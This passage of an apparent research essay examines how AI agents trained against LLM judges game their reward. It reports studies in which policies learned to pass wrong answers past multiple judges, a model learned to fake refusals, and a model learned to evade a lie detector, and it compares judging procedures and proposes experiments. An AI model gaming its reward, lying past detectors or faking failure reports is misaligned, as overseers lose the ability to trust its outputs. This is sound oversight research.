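The limits in the table are calculated from accuracy before training, so they are reliable only if training doesn't make the agent worse. In the example with the critic, misleading actions rose from 10% to 30%, and the limit would have risen with them. A developer can use the limit to guess where gaming is likely to be a problem but has to keep measuring accuracy.

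Selection without any training had a similar effect on code. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then kept the one that the same model judged best. With a single program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points above the pass rate on hidden tests. With the best of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

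Adding judges didn't stop the gaming in training either. Zhou rewarded a mathematics answer only when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all approved it. The share of wrong answers that all three passed rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge not used in training passed 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%, so the policy had apparently learned to get wrong answers past judges in general.

### Judging before reading the answer

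The judge did far better when it worked out its own answer first. Zhou had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge assess wrong answers from the trained model in four ways:

| Procedure | Wrong answers passed |
|---|---|
| Score the answer as shown | 91% |
| Recompute the answer, then score | 72% |
| Write down its own answer, then compare | 1.2% |
| Solve the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

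In the second procedure, unlike the third, the answer shown to the judge could influence its calculation. A judge that answers independently can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so it passes wrong answers no more often than it fails those problems itself, which was about 7% of the time.

The judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer passed none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs when it was used as the training reward. This reward prevented gaming, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat over two rounds.

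Other evidence supports keeping the proposer's argument from the judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on answers with and without explanations. When a plausible explanation was added, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect, compared with 10% when the explanation had no real content. Explanations written to persuade were no more effective than plain ones, so an agent can benefit from explaining itself without learning to persuade.

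Independent judgement helps least when the approver is bad at the task, which is when it most needs help. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the mathematics problems, far more than the agent, which wasn't allowed to reason. On code, writing its own solution first reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 points to 23. It increased the gap from 59 points to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. An approver weaker than the agent would often be in the smaller judge's position.

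The method also needs answers that the judge can match exactly. Before reading an agent's proposal to contact a supplier, an approver could write down what it would do next, such as checking the stock. But a mismatch wouldn't prove the agent was wrong, and rejecting every mismatch would remove the benefit of an agent with better ideas than its approver.

### Does assistance make honesty easier?

The optimistic argument is that gaming will fall if misleading actions earn less reward than the honest ones an agent can produce, because training reinforces whatever earns reward most reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a controlled experiment that supports this. When a checker for arithmetic answers wrongly accepted anything containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When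 a similar trick worked only half the time, the model didn't learn it. On this view, exposing a trick in half of its uses may be enough, and a critic that keeps learning can respond to the next trick as well. The proposer that Kenton and colleagues told to hide mistakes also went back to solving problems.

Sceptics reply that the assistance doesn't change what the agent is trained to do. The agent still earns the highest reward for whatever the assisted approver overrates most. A critic catches crude hacks first, which developers would have noticed anyway. The remaining hacks are ones that both critic and approver miss, so the developer gets fewer warnings and may trust the agent more. Gould and colleagues worry that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. The refusing Llama model fits this description well. It took hundreds of training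 steps to find a hack that fooled a better judge, and that hack also worked on stronger judges.

The closest thing to a direct test is Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They trained a Llama model on questions it could answer truthfully or with a lie. A detector that read a language model's internal activity flagged suspected lies for an expert. Unflagged answers went only to cheaper, simulated raters who preferred lies. An undetected lie scored 2, a true answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

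When the detector caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers. When it caught 57%, the model lied in 93%. If the detector caught a share $q$ of lies at random, lying would pay only when

$$2(1-q)-q>1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\tfrac13$$

A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore have deterred the model, but it didn't, because the model could learn which lies the detector missed instead of lying at random. This supports the sceptics' account of how models evade detection, but the result at 95% supports the optimists' claim that good enough detection leads to honesty. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model also kept the model truthful. So did training on a fixed set of answers, in most cases, because the model couldn't try out new lies.

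For tasks the agent can do, the stronger case is that gaming falls rather than moves elsewhere. The model in the "python" experiment could earn more reward by solving problems than by using a trick that worked half the time. If it could have solved only a fifth of the problems, the trick would have earned more. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn any reward.

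On tasks that the agent can't do, honesty will score lower than gaming unless the approver gives some credit for an honest report of failure. Giving that credit is probably a good policy, but the Llama model's refusals are a reminder that an agent can also learn to fake such reports.

### Observations that would separate the two views

The basic experiment needs two copies of an agent, one trained against an approver alone and the other against the same approver with a critic. Training should continue well after approval levels off, because the refusal strategy appeared only late. Each setup also needs several runs, since two of Zhou's five Gemma runs showed no hacking at all. Researchers would then count mistaken approvals by kind, using an answer key, hidden tests or people who have not seen the critiques. The total should fall and stay low if the optimists are right, whereas the sceptics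 expect the kinds that the critic catches to fall while others rise to replace them.

In mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues found evidence that gaming falls, but they didn't break down the remaining mistaken approvals by type, so some of the gaming may have moved elsewhere.

A developer also needs to measure how subtle the remaining mistakes are. It could give experts the mistakes that got past each approver and record how long they take to find each flaw. Suppose the assisted approver lets through 60 misleading actions instead of 300, but experts need an hour to find each flaw instead of five minutes. Gaming would then be rarer but harder to detect, and the developer would have to decide whether that is an improvement. It probably is for an agent that books restaurants, but for one that writes security software, 60 flaws that take an hour to find could be worse than 300 that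 a routine review would catch.

It would also help to vary the strength of the critic and the difficulty of the task. If the optimists are right, there should be a threshold like Cundy and Gleave's, above which the agent stops trying to mislead, and it should be higher on harder tasks. If stronger critics instead leave the share of misleading actions unchanged and only increase the time experts need, the sceptics are right. A developer can look for early signs with little effort by using Lyu and colleagues' product to estimate before training which flaw an agent will exploit next, blocking that flaw, and seeing whether the following one takes longer to appear.
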